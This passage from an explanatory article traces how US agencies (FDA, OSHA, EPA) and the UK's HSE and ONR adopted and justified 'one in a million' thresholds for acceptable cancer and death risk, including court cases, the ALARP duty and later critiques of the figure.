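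Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result and added that the law allowed OSHA to leave *de minimis* risks alone, since "perfect safety is a chimera". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, argued that scientists often can't measure a risk well enough to call it significant. If OSHA had to wait until they could, he said, workers would stay exposed to risks that might prove serious. The plurality had tried to reduce this problem by letting OSHA use cautious assumptions and not requiring it to calculate an exact probability.

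Agencies calculated risks anyway, and Callahan and Sexton (2007), in *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, credit the decision with a major push towards numerical risk assessment. OSHA generally took Stevens's one in a thousand as its benchmark for a significant risk. By the 1990s, according to Sadowitz and Graham, labour groups were worried that OSHA and some industry lawyers had begun to treat one in a thousand as the level below which OSHA should do nothing. Stevens had offered it as an example of a risk big enough to regulate, not as the minimum. The groups backed a bill that would have let OSHA regulate any cancer risk above one in a million. As of 2026, OSHA must still find a significant risk before it regulates, so its benchmark works as a trigger for regulation, set at a thousand times the FDA's number.

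### Two dyes and an outright ban

Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 were old cosmetic colourings that caused cancer in laboratory animals, which should have been enough to ban them under the Delaney Clause for colour additives. But people put these dyes on their skin in low concentrations, and a panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red.

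The FDA approved both dyes in August 1986. It admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid this, but claimed an "inherent authority" to overlook trivial risks. It also announced that, in general, any lifetime risk below one in a million would count as trivial. In the residue rule, the FDA had used the number to apply an exception that Congress had written, but now it was using the number to create a new one.

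*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988) traces the decade of reinterpretation that led up to this. Richard Merrill was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977 and took part in some of the decisions. The agency made essentially the same argument in 1985 for methylene chloride, an animal carcinogen used to decaffeinate coffee. Merrill thought the result was arguably sound policy if one trusted the risk estimates.

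Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approval of the dyes. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FDA's reading of the law but agreed with the agency about nearly everything else. Judge Stephen Williams assumed that the estimates were right and called the risks trivial. The riskier of the two dyes carried a lifetime risk of one in nine million. To illustrate a risk nine times as high, one in a million, Williams used two comparisons from the cosmetics industry: eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington.

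Williams accepted that the ban could make people less safe. The Delaney Clause covered only carcinogens, and the FDA could approve other toxic dyes under a more flexible standard. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might replace it with a toxic one whose risk was 1 in 10 million.

The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had told the agency to weigh many factors when judging other hazards, but for carcinogens it had simply barred the FDA from listing any dye that induces cancer in animals. In 1960 some scientists had asked a House committee to let the government permit a minute amount of a carcinogen when experts judged it probably harmless. The committee refused because it thought this would weaken the clause. Williams thought this position was at least understandable, since legislators were alarmed about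 cancer and saw little value in dyes, which Delaney said had none "except so-called eye appeal". If the rule turned out badly, the FDA could ask Congress to change it.

The *de minimis* exception created more work for the FDA than the ban did, because the agency had to complete the animal tests and then a risk assessment before it could call these risks trivial. Saving an agency work is a common reason for such exceptions, but it didn't apply here.

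As a fallback, the FDA argued that a substance could cause tumours in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense, if the risk to people was small enough. The court rejected this argument because it amounted to the same exception. Peter Barton Hutt, whom Rodricks credits with proposing the one-in-a-million figure, was a lawyer for the cosmetics trade association, which was on the losing side.

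The colour clause is still in force in 2026 and has no one-in-a-million exception. Shaheen recounts that in October 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned the FDA to ban Red No. 3, another colouring that had caused cancer in animals, from food and ingested drugs. The FDA revoked its approval in January 2025, although it said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans.

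### Pesticides and the 1996 law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits on pesticide residues in food, tried the same exception a year after the FDA lost. EPA's problem was that Congress had set different rules for residues in raw and processed food, as the National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* described in 1987. When setting a limit for a raw crop, EPA could weigh the pesticide's risks against its benefits to the food supply. The same limit also covered food processed from that crop. But if processing, such as drying grapes into raisins, concentrated the residue above the limit, the residue legally became a food additive, and the Delaney Clause for food additives banned it if it was carcinogenic.

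A pesticide could therefore be lawful on grapes and unlawful in raisins. Worse, whether a residue becomes concentrated has little to do with how dangerous it is, so EPA might have to ban a weak carcinogen that concentrates while allowing a stronger one that doesn't.

In 1988 EPA announced that it would tolerate carcinogenic residues in processed food if the risk was *de minimis*, and it left its existing approvals for four pesticides in place. The Ninth Circuit overturned the decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Judge Mary Schroeder held that Congress had meant to ban carcinogenic additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved". EPA had asked the court to prefer a more enlightened scheme to the one Congress had enacted, but Schroeder said that only Congress, not the court or EPA, could make that change. Hutt had again appeared for the industry side, and Schroeder quoted against it a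 food-law textbook he had written with Merrill, which explained that the clause "affords no flexibility" once its conditions are met.

Congress changed the law in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 0. The Act redefined "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues but left all three versions of the Delaney Clause in place, as Turner (1998) explains in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*. Many newspapers had wrongly reported that the Act repealed the clause.

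The Act replaced the ban on concentrated residues with a single safety standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The one-in-a-million figure comes from the legislative history, where a committee report explained what the standard should mean for cancer. The figure is not in the standard itself, but the editors' summary of Turner's article wrongly presents it that way. A committee report can guide an agency and the judges who review its work, but Congress doesn't enact it. EPA could therefore adopt a different figure without violating the statute's text, though it would have to defend the change.

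The statutory standard is still in force in 2026, and EPA usually interprets it as a limit of one in a million. Turner asked how many cancers per pesticide that limit would permit, suggesting 250 or 500. With roughly the 1996 US population of 265 million, a lifetime risk of one in a million for everyone would mean about 265 cancers over a lifetime. The Act also requires EPA to consider exposure to several residues together, which a limit on each pesticide alone would not account for.

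### Air pollution and waste sites

EPA's other programmes applied the number differently. Sadowitz and Graham observe that the FDA had used one in a million to protect some 200 million people who ate meat, while several EPA offices used it for a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure. If all 200 million meat-eaters ran the risk the FDA permitted, about 200 of them would get cancer. The expected number of cancers may be close to zero when only the person living at a factory fence runs that risk and everyone else runs less. The same limit can therefore allow far fewer cancers at a factory than in the food supply.

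EPA had more freedom with air pollution than with food additives. The Clean Air Act required it to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that this did not mean eliminating all risk. EPA had to decide which risks were acceptable "in the world in which we live". Three months later, the same court refused an exception for the two dyes because Congress had used much more rigid language in the law on dyes.

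EPA worked out its answer in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, which has two steps:

1. Decide what risk is acceptable, without considering cost. EPA presumed that the most exposed person should face a lifetime cancer risk no higher than about 1 in 10,000.
2. Add the margin of safety. EPA would try to bring as many people as possible to a risk of one in a million or less, this time taking cost, feasibility and scientific uncertainty into account.

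In this scheme, EPA treated 1 in 10,000 as a presumptive limit, not a rigid one, and one in a million as a goal. If the most exposed neighbour of a plant faced a risk of 1 in 2,000, EPA would normally require a fivefold reduction, to 1 in 10,000, whatever it cost. It would then decide how much of the remaining hundredfold reduction, to one in a million, was worth making.

A year later Congress added a one-in-a-million trigger for further regulation to the Clean Air Act. Under the 1990 amendments, EPA first sets technology standards that require factories to install the best controls industry can achieve. Section 112(f)(2) then requires EPA to set a further standard for a group of carcinogen-emitting factories if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, but not if the risk is lower. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk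 Assessment* (1994) describes the role of risk figures under the amendments as secondary but still important.

Crossing the trigger doesn't oblige EPA to bring the risk back below it. The further standard has to provide an ample margin of safety, which EPA determines using the two steps from 1989. A remaining risk of five in a million would require a review, but EPA could find that the existing controls were enough. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit rejected environmental groups' argument that the law required a reduction to one in a million. Both the trigger and the 1989 approach remain in force in 2026.

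When EPA cleans up abandoned waste sites under the Superfund programme, it generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million for an exposed individual. EPA starts from one in a million when it sets a clean-up goal, but the final goal can be looser if conditions at the site justify it. This range still applies in 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, was more permissive than EPA. In a 1993 statement that Sadowitz and Graham quote, it put acceptable lifetime risk at about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times the top of EPA's range. Both agencies thought the practical effect was largely the same, because EPA tended to set ambitious limits and grant exceptions, while the Commission set looser limits and pushed plants to do better. In 1990, the Commission had also tried to define radiation doses "below regulatory concern". Its proposed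 dose for decommissioned sites carried a lifetime risk of about 3.5 in 10,000, or 350 times the FDA's figure. The Commission never adopted it because the public objected.

### What agencies did in 132 decisions

In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens to find out how large a risk had to be before agencies acted in practice, which rules and court opinions don't show. They used the risk estimates available to officials at the time, taken from the Federal Register and supporting documents. For each decision, they recorded up to three figures: the lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the number of cancers expected in the whole exposed population.

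For exposures of the general public, agencies had acted on every chemical with an individual risk above 4 in 1,000. They had not acted on risks below one in a million, except in one FDA decision.

The number of people exposed did not, by itself, strongly predict whether an agency would regulate. In the 58 cases with the necessary data, it ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, the entire US population. A pattern appeared when Travis and colleagues compared individual risk with the expected number of cancers and added 19 decisions about workplaces. As the expected number rose, agencies acted at lower individual risks:

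| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Few cancers expected | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | about 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Agencies decided whether to regulate risks between the two levels mostly by cost. They regulated when saving a life cost less than about $2 million and otherwise did not, although this finding is based on only 23 chemicals.

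For example, EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make elemental phosphorus because so few people lived close enough to be at risk that it expected only a small fraction of one cancer death a year. The agency conceded that the risk to the people most exposed was relatively high and might have justified action on its own.

The adjustment for population was far from proportional. If 9,700 people each had a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer, about one of them would get it. If 230 million people each had a one-in-a-million risk, about 230 would. Agencies were a hundred times stricter about individual risk in the second case, but tolerated more than two hundred times as many cancers.

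Only six of the decisions behind the table dated from before 1980, so these levels mainly reflect the Reagan administration's choices. Travis and colleagues reported that regulators before 1980 had generally treated one in a million as the *de minimis* level for populations of any size. The looser level of 1 in 10,000 for small groups rested entirely on decisions made after 1983. The estimates of population risk were also rough. Analysts had calculated almost a third of them by multiplying the most exposed person's risk by the whole exposed population, which overstates the total.

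Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. Another 1987 review, by Rodricks and others, compared three agencies and found that they had no uniform level for insignificant risk. The two findings are compatible, because agencies can agree about very large and very small risks while differing over the wide range in between. Many of the risks they permitted fell in that range. According to a later analysis cited in the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, 70% of the regulated carcinogens still carried an estimated lifetime risk above one in a million after regulation, and 30% carried a risk above 1 in 10,000.

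## How did the UK arrive at one in a million per year?

The FDA chose its number to settle what "no residue" meant. HSE, by contrast, needed to decide how much risk a factory or power station may impose on its workers and people living nearby. It compared that risk with annual accident statistics and expressed its limits per year as well.

HSE first needed such limits for chemical works. In the late 1970s it began advising local authorities on whether to allow new building near these works, and by 1992 it had assessed more than 5,000 cases in detail. In 1989 it published the criteria behind this advice, which included a figure of one in a million a year. HSE drew on about ten years of its own work on major hazards and on the thinking of an official advisory committee, which had quoted a 1983 Royal Society study group. HSE also borrowed ideas from a document on nuclear power that it had published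 in 1988. The 1992 revision of that document contains HSE's fullest explanation of its limits.

### Layfield's request

The nuclear document began with Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, he asked HSE to set out openly how much risk from nuclear power would be tolerable, both for individual workers and members of the public and for society as a whole. He thought public opinion should underlie any evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. As a first step, he wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to.

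HSE described this attitude as new. Until then, people had tended to leave the size of industrial risks to experts. Many experts thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. Others said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would stir up objections to things that didn't really bother anyone. HSE replied that many people were bothered, and had become more so since Layfield wrote.

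Pressure for this kind of openness predated the nuclear debate. Holmes, an HSE official giving a personal view in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, traces it to the Robens Committee of 1972. The committee's recommendations led to the creation of HSE and gave workers' representatives a larger part in safety decisions. Holmes credits the 1988 document with moving past the premise that things were either safe or unsafe.

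The first edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* came out in February 1988. HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, invited comments and published them all that November. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document closely at the inquiry into another proposed nuclear station, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. He reported in 1990, largely accepting it as a clear and accurate account but proposing some stricter figures. HSE took the comments and both inquiries into account in the 1992 edition. HSE's Director General, John Rimington, chaired the working group, which included an Oxford psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the chairman of an industrial gas company.

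HSE wrote that experts alone could not decide whether a risk was tolerable, because the decision belonged to the people who had to bear the risk. Parliament and the public would have to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

### Three regions and a duty to do better

HSE sorts risks into three regions, using tests it considers very similar to those people apply in daily life. People refuse some risks outright, ignore others and tolerate the rest for the sake of a benefit.

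| Region | Risk of death per year, workers | Risk of death per year, public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep precautions in place; HSE does not usually ask for more |

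In 1992 HSE also gave the broadly acceptable region a lower limit, the point at which a risk became "truly negligible" compared with the other risks people run. One in a million a year is the region's upper limit, so HSE could call that risk "not altogether negligible" and still see no need to spend money on reducing it.

Most of the regulator's work concerns the middle region, where the ALARP duty is the main factor in how safe a plant has to be. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate regulator since 2014, quotes it in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). The court compared the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. Employers must make that sacrifice unless it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so they must act even when the two are roughly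 equal.

HSE's guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, reduced this to two questions: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? A company could answer the second by comparing the cost of a measure with the value of preventing the deaths and other losses it would avert. HSE called the ratio of cost to benefit the "proportion factor". In the tolerable region, the company had to accept a ratio of at least 1, and the required ratio rose as the risk approached the unacceptable region. HSE mentioned 10 as a possible maximum.

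Suppose 50 workers at a plant each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, the most that HSE would tolerate. A new safety system that halved that risk for 20 years would prevent 50 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.5 expected deaths. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, in 2008 figures, so the benefit would be £825,000. With a proportion factor of 10, the company would have to install the system unless it cost more than £8.25 million.

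Now suppose the same workers start from a risk of two in a million. Halving it would prevent 0.001 expected deaths, worth £1,650. Even if HSE applied a factor of 10, which it would not do for so low a risk, the company could refuse to spend more than £16,500 over the 20 years. Very few safety measures are therefore worth their cost close to the lower boundary, and an inspector who looked for them would mostly be wasting time.

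"Gross" has never had an exact meaning. According to ONR, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to count when judging disproportion, and ONR has no formula of its own. It starts from evidence given to Layfield's inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks, then judges each case separately.

### How HSE derived its three numbers

HSE set the upper limit first, starting from the risks that British workers already ran. In 1992 it found that a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any industry. The riskier groups included coalface workers, roofers and offshore oil workers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, exceeded 1 in 1,000. HSE therefore took that figure as the dividing line between a risk that was just tolerable for a large part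 of a working life and one that was unacceptable for all but exceptional groups.

This step turns a description of the risks workers put up with into a standard for the risks employers may ask them to take. It depends on the workers having had some real choice and on HSE knowing the size of the risks, which HSE admitted was difficult because of gaps in the statistics.

HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 by dividing the limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, by ten. It wrote that "it seems clear" that the limit for any member of the public had to be at least ten times stricter. Earlier in the document, HSE had explained why the public should have some extra protection: workers accept risk in return for pay, whereas a plant's neighbours do not choose its risks, and people demand that such extra risks be very low compared with those they choose. These reasons do not explain why the factor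 should be ten rather than five or fifty. Since HSE in effect called for a factor of "at least" ten, 1 in 10,000 was the loosest limit that its own reasoning allowed.

HSE then noted that 1 in 10,000 was, "as it happens", the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident. The comparison made the limit easier to explain, but HSE didn't derive the number from it.

HSE set the lower boundary independently of the two upper limits. It asked at what level of risk it would no longer be reasonable to consider spending money on further improvements, as long as existing precautions stayed in place. That level, it wrote, "might be taken to be" one in a million a year. HSE reasoned that such a risk adds very little to the ordinary risks of life, and that it doesn't worry people or change their ordinary behaviour if there is some benefit and somebody is taking proper precautions.

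The second reason is about what people do, so we can check it against HSE's other examples. Lightning, at 1 in 10 million, leads people to take only a few simple precautions. Traffic, at about 1 in 10,000, does not keep people off the roads, but HSE thought they took the number of deaths as a warning to be cautious. On this evidence, people start to change their behaviour somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million. A boundary of 1 in 100,000 would fit the examples about as well, and HSE didn't explain why it preferred one in a million.

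The estimated risk from British nuclear stations was also already close to one in a million a year. HSE estimated that a plant's normal operation exposed people living nearby to an average risk of no more than one in a million a year. Earlier calculations had given about the same figure for accidents, for the hypothetical person at greatest risk from a plant that only just met the inspectors' original design principles. HSE added the two risks together, allowed for how people really live, and concluded that most neighbours faced a risk at or near one in a million a year, while a few faced a risk near 1 in 100,000 or slightly above it.

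HSE did not give this as a reason for its choice, but the choice did affect the industry. If HSE had set the threshold at the risk of death by lightning, 1 in 10 million, most people living near a nuclear station would have faced a risk well above it.

### Barnes's stricter figures

Barnes had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public, ten times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE read this as a condition for approving the new station at Hinkley Point rather than a rule for all industrial plants. It kept its general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a "benchmark" for new nuclear stations, because designers could broadly achieve it and assessors could measure it.

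A benchmark in this sense is a target that new plants should generally meet but existing plants need not. It lets a regulator raise standards as technology improves without declaring existing plants intolerable. People living near a new reactor could therefore expect a limit ten times stricter than people living near an old chemical works did, although a death from either would be just as bad. HSE openly accepted such differences, on the grounds that some hazards are more readily acceptable than others.

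For workers, Barnes suggested that the *average* risk at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on whom the operator counts. Suppose 100 radiation workers each run a risk of 1 in 2,500 a year. If the operator includes 100 unexposed office staff in the calculation, the average falls to 1 in 5,000 and the plant meets the standard, although nobody is safer. HSE thought the figure would be more useful as a check for managers.

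### New homes and the "dangerous dose"

The criteria for building near chemical works are based on the risk of receiving a **dangerous dose** rather than the risk of death. A dose of heat, blast pressure or toxic gas is dangerous if it could kill susceptible people and would cause severe distress or injury to most others. HSE calculates the yearly chance that a hypothetical resident of a house on the proposed building site would receive at least such a dose, and uses the result to advise the planning authority.

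HSE treats the risk to ordinary housing as negligible if it is below one in a million a year. It automatically reports a substantial risk if the figure is above ten in a million and 25 or more people would live in the development, since a group of that size probably includes someone who is highly susceptible. Between the two levels, it considers the size of the development and other details. If a high proportion of the residents would be vulnerable, the lower level drops to one in 3 million.

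HSE used the dangerous dose because people differ so much in what they can survive. A cloud of chlorine that puts a healthy adult in hospital might kill someone with weak lungs, so any single estimate of the chance of death would hide a large variation. HSE acknowledged that this makes the result harder to compare with the risk of dying from other causes, because the comparison takes an extra judgement. For example, if one in ten people who received a dangerous dose died (an invented figure), the planning limit of one in a million would correspond to a one in 10 million risk of death.

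The upper figure for new homes, ten in a million, is numerically ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that HSE tolerates for people already living near a plant, and it applies to a lesser harm. HSE chose the stricter figure because refusing permission for new houses is fairly cheap, whereas making an existing plant safer can be very expensive.

HSE has not always distinguished between the two harms. In 2001, in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE described the planning criteria in terms of a dangerous dose and then, in the next paragraph, restated them as limits on the risk of death. In its later guidance for chemical sites, HSE told inspectors to distinguish a dangerous dose from death.

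### Did the number come from the FDA?

No published evidence connects HSE's figure to the FDA's. HSE based its figure on British accident statistics and its view of how people behave, and cited no FDA document in 1992. The chemical criteria go back to the Royal Society. In describing the framework's background, Holmes names Robens and Layfield but no American agency.

American ideas could still have had an indirect influence. By 1992 the FDA's number had been in circulation for fifteen years. HSE suggested several American works for further reading, including an article on the EPA's guidelines for risk assessment and another co-written by R. Wilson, who compiled the list of activities that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death. The EPA's benzene rule of 1989 also had a presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of one in a million, the same two figures that HSE used for the public,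 but it applied them to risk over a lifetime rather than per year.

That difference makes simple copying unlikely. If HSE had taken the number from the US agency, it would also have had to change cancer to death, and it had its own reasons for an annual limit on deaths. More likely, both agencies were looking for a risk that most people would regard as trivial, and both settled on a round number.

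### From nuclear power to every industry

*Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the framework to all the risks HSE regulates. HSE published a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. According to HSE, nobody identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties. The final version of 2001 gave one in a million a year as a guideline for both workers and the public, and justified it mainly by comparing it with the much larger background risk of death.

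HSE also set out the theory behind the three regions. Regulators, it wrote, generally use one of three kinds of rule:

- An *equity* rule gives everyone the same minimum protection, whatever it costs.
- A *utility* rule compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit.
- A *technology* rule requires the best available controls.

Each of these rules has a weakness when used alone. An equity rule can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility rule sets no upper limit on the risk to one person, and a technology rule could force a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's framework applies the equity rule to the highest risks and mainly the utility rule to lower ones, with the technology rule in a supporting role throughout. The one-in-a-million boundary therefore falls in the range where costs and benefits matter most. Unlike the upper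 limits, it does not give people a right to a certain level of safety.

In 1992 HSE had said that the regulator need not ask for further improvement if it was satisfied that a plant's risks would really be below the line. The 2001 document was clearer, adding a reminder that the ALARP duty still applies to such risks. The law hadn't changed, since the duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which has no exemption for small risks.

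In practice the difference is modest. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE told inspectors to assume that extra measures were not reasonably practicable for risks below the line, as long as the company followed good practice. But it added that the company should at least consider any obvious, cheap measure.

The condition about good practice matters more than the number. HSE expects every employer to follow recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, an employer can't remove it on the grounds that people use the machine so briefly that their risk of death is below one in a million.

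HSE's own figures also show that its practice follows the line only loosely. In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work in the service sector, where jobs were far safer than in mining or construction, was 1 in 388,565. That is about 2.6 in a million, so the average service job fell in the "tolerable" region rather than the "broadly acceptable" one. The average risk from domestic gas was below the line, yet HSE kept taking enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

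The upper limits mattered even less from day to day. HSE said they "rarely bite" because most British industries keep risks well below them. Even in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, the average risk in 1999/2000 was 1 in 14,564, about a fifteenth of the limit for workers.

The FDA had adopted one in a million for cancer-causing chemicals, but HSE did not apply it to them. For such chemicals in the workplace, HSE usually lacked the data to estimate the probability of harm from a given exposure, although it had an estimate for lung cancer from one type of asbestos. It set the exposure limits according to what employers could reasonably achieve in the activity where exposure was hardest to control. HSE noted that these limits do not correspond to its numerical boundaries.

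### The nuclear regulator's targets today

ONR has kept HSE's lower figure. For an individual's risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site, ONR sets a "Basic Safety Objective" of one in a million a year, below which the risk is broadly acceptable, and a "Basic Safety Level" of 1 in 10,000 a year, above which it is unacceptable. Both figures apply to people on and off the site. The limit for workers is therefore ten times stricter than HSE's 1 in 1,000, but it covers only accidents that expose people to radiation, while HSE's covers all the risks of the job.

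These targets are policy, and companies have no legal duty to make their risks "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable". ONR calls its objective a pragmatic way to direct its resources and warns that it is "not a green light" for companies to stop looking for improvements. Most nuclear activities fall in the tolerable region, so the argument is usually about whether a company has done enough to reduce risk, rather than whether it has reached one in a million.

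A plant that exceeds the upper figure should not operate unless there is no alternative. Sometimes there is none because shutting down would not remove the danger, as with a store full of old radioactive waste. In such cases ONR asks for proof that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, and for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible.

The figure also serves as an actual threshold in deciding when a licence holder stops being responsible for a nuclear site. Under ONR's policy, that responsibility lasts until the remaining radioactivity gives the most exposed person a risk of death below one in a million a year.

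ONR does not use the framework for security. An intelligent adversary plans around existing defences, and ONR considers this kind of threat less suited to numerical estimates than many safety problems are. It judges security by the government's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable a target is, and how much harm an attack could do.

The government may soon set these numbers itself. In the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed an "erosion of the ALARP principle" for steady increases in the cost of designing, building and running nuclear facilities. The taskforce argued that regulators had become too cautious, and that companies overcomplicated their designs and paperwork to avoid being challenged. It proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with the power to define acceptable levels of risk for workers,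 the public and the environment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it also recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define a national standard for tolerable risk.

The UK government accepted all the recommendations and expected to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. In its 2026 response, the government promised a "clear, proportionate framework for assessing risks". In June 2025, HSE was also reviewing the ALARP guidelines its inspectors had used since 2001.

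## Can the number be justified?

The FDA judged a one-in-a-million risk insignificant, and HSE judged that people don't change their behaviour over a risk of that size, but neither derived the figure from anything. To justify it, somebody would have to show why a regulator should set the threshold there and not at a risk ten times larger or smaller.

### The officials who couldn't explain it

In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991), a toxicologist, described telephoning the White House, EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of EPA and many others to ask where the one-in-a-million figure came from. No official at an agency that used the figure knew its basis, and one federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions". One person had assumed the figure was chosen because one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase". Others guessed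 that it was the chance of being struck by lightning, or that somebody had thought it "doable".

Kelly traced the one-in-a-million figure to Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in cranberries, and Flemming, the health secretary, advised people not to buy them. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what levels, and the institute's director asked Mantel to work out how many animals a safety test needed. Mantel later said of the 1 in 100 million figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

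The FDA's Federal Register notices from the 1970s document where the number came from. The agency found 1 in 100 million needlessly strict and 1 in 10,000 not cautious enough. But the notices contain no calculation that yields one in a million, so Kelly had good grounds for calling it arbitrary. They also concern drug residues in meat, and give no reason why the EPA should hold a waste site to the same limit.

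Kelly is less convincing on two other points. The claim that the FDA received only two comments on its proposed rules is hard to reconcile with the agency's 1979 notice, which mentions many commenters who had objected to the 1973 figure. Kelly also argues that the FDA meant the number only as a screening level, below which a risk needs no attention, and that other agencies mistook it for the highest risk they could accept. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile an hour has practically stopped, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit. The comparison suits waste sites, where EPA's own rules treat one in a million as a starting point. But the FDA used the number as a limit from the beginning, since it would not approve a drug until the company had a test sensitive enough to meet it.

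### Rival levels on one scale

Other bodies have also set levels below which they consider a risk too small to worry about. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body, chose an annual risk of death of 1 in 10 million. It reasoned that people show little concern about a risk of death of around 1 in 100,000 a year, so a risk a hundred times smaller "would appear to be trivial and negligible". *Military / radiation "acceptable risk" numbers* (2026), a set of unsigned research notes, quotes this reasoning from a 1987 chapter by Charles Meinhold. Cornwell and Meyer (1997), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, report that in 1989 the Dutch government set an even lower level, treating risks from industrial sites as acceptable below 1 in 100 million a year.

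| Level | Harm | Per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan | Cancer | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | Death | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| FDA | Cancer | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million |
| NCRP | Death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 143,000 |
| HSE | Death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,300 |

The highest of these levels is 7,000 times the lowest. If there were a natural point at which a risk stops mattering, experts who looked for it separately should have arrived at more similar levels.

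Even a single body's risk level can change. The NCRP called a risk of 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) negligible and converted it into a dose of 0.01 millisieverts a year. On the conversion that HSE was using by 1992, that dose carries a risk of 5 in 10 million, five times the NCRP's level.

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more familiar complaint, which Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) discuss in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, that it is arbitrary to ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. This objection is weak, because every speed limit is arbitrary in the same way. Peterson himself answers that the boundary is vague, with some risks clearly negligible, others clearly not, and no sharp line between them. But a vague boundary doesn't help a regulator much when its upper end is 7,000 times its lower end.

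### Small beside everything else

HSE's main argument in 2001 was that a one-in-a-million annual risk of death is tiny compared with the background risk, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Adding it increases the background risk by a ten-thousandth. Kelly makes a similar comparison for cancer. An American's lifetime chance of getting cancer is about 1 in 3, and an added risk at the FDA's limit raises that chance by 0.0003%.

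For one person, the expected loss of life is very small. Someone with 40 years left to live who faces HSE's one-in-a-million risk for a year loses about 21 minutes of life on average. At the FDA's limit, the average loss is about eight minutes over a whole lifetime, assuming every cancer is fatal and shortens life by 15 years. Most people would sensibly give up that much for a modest convenience.

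But the comparison doesn't show that the deaths are unimportant. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from about 0% to 0.5%, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises it from 1% to 1.5%, and statisticians can tell that 5 deaths in every 15 are due to the substance, but not which 5. The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, and the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. Each substance kills 5 more people in every thousand, even though the extra deaths are harder to detect when the background risk is higher.

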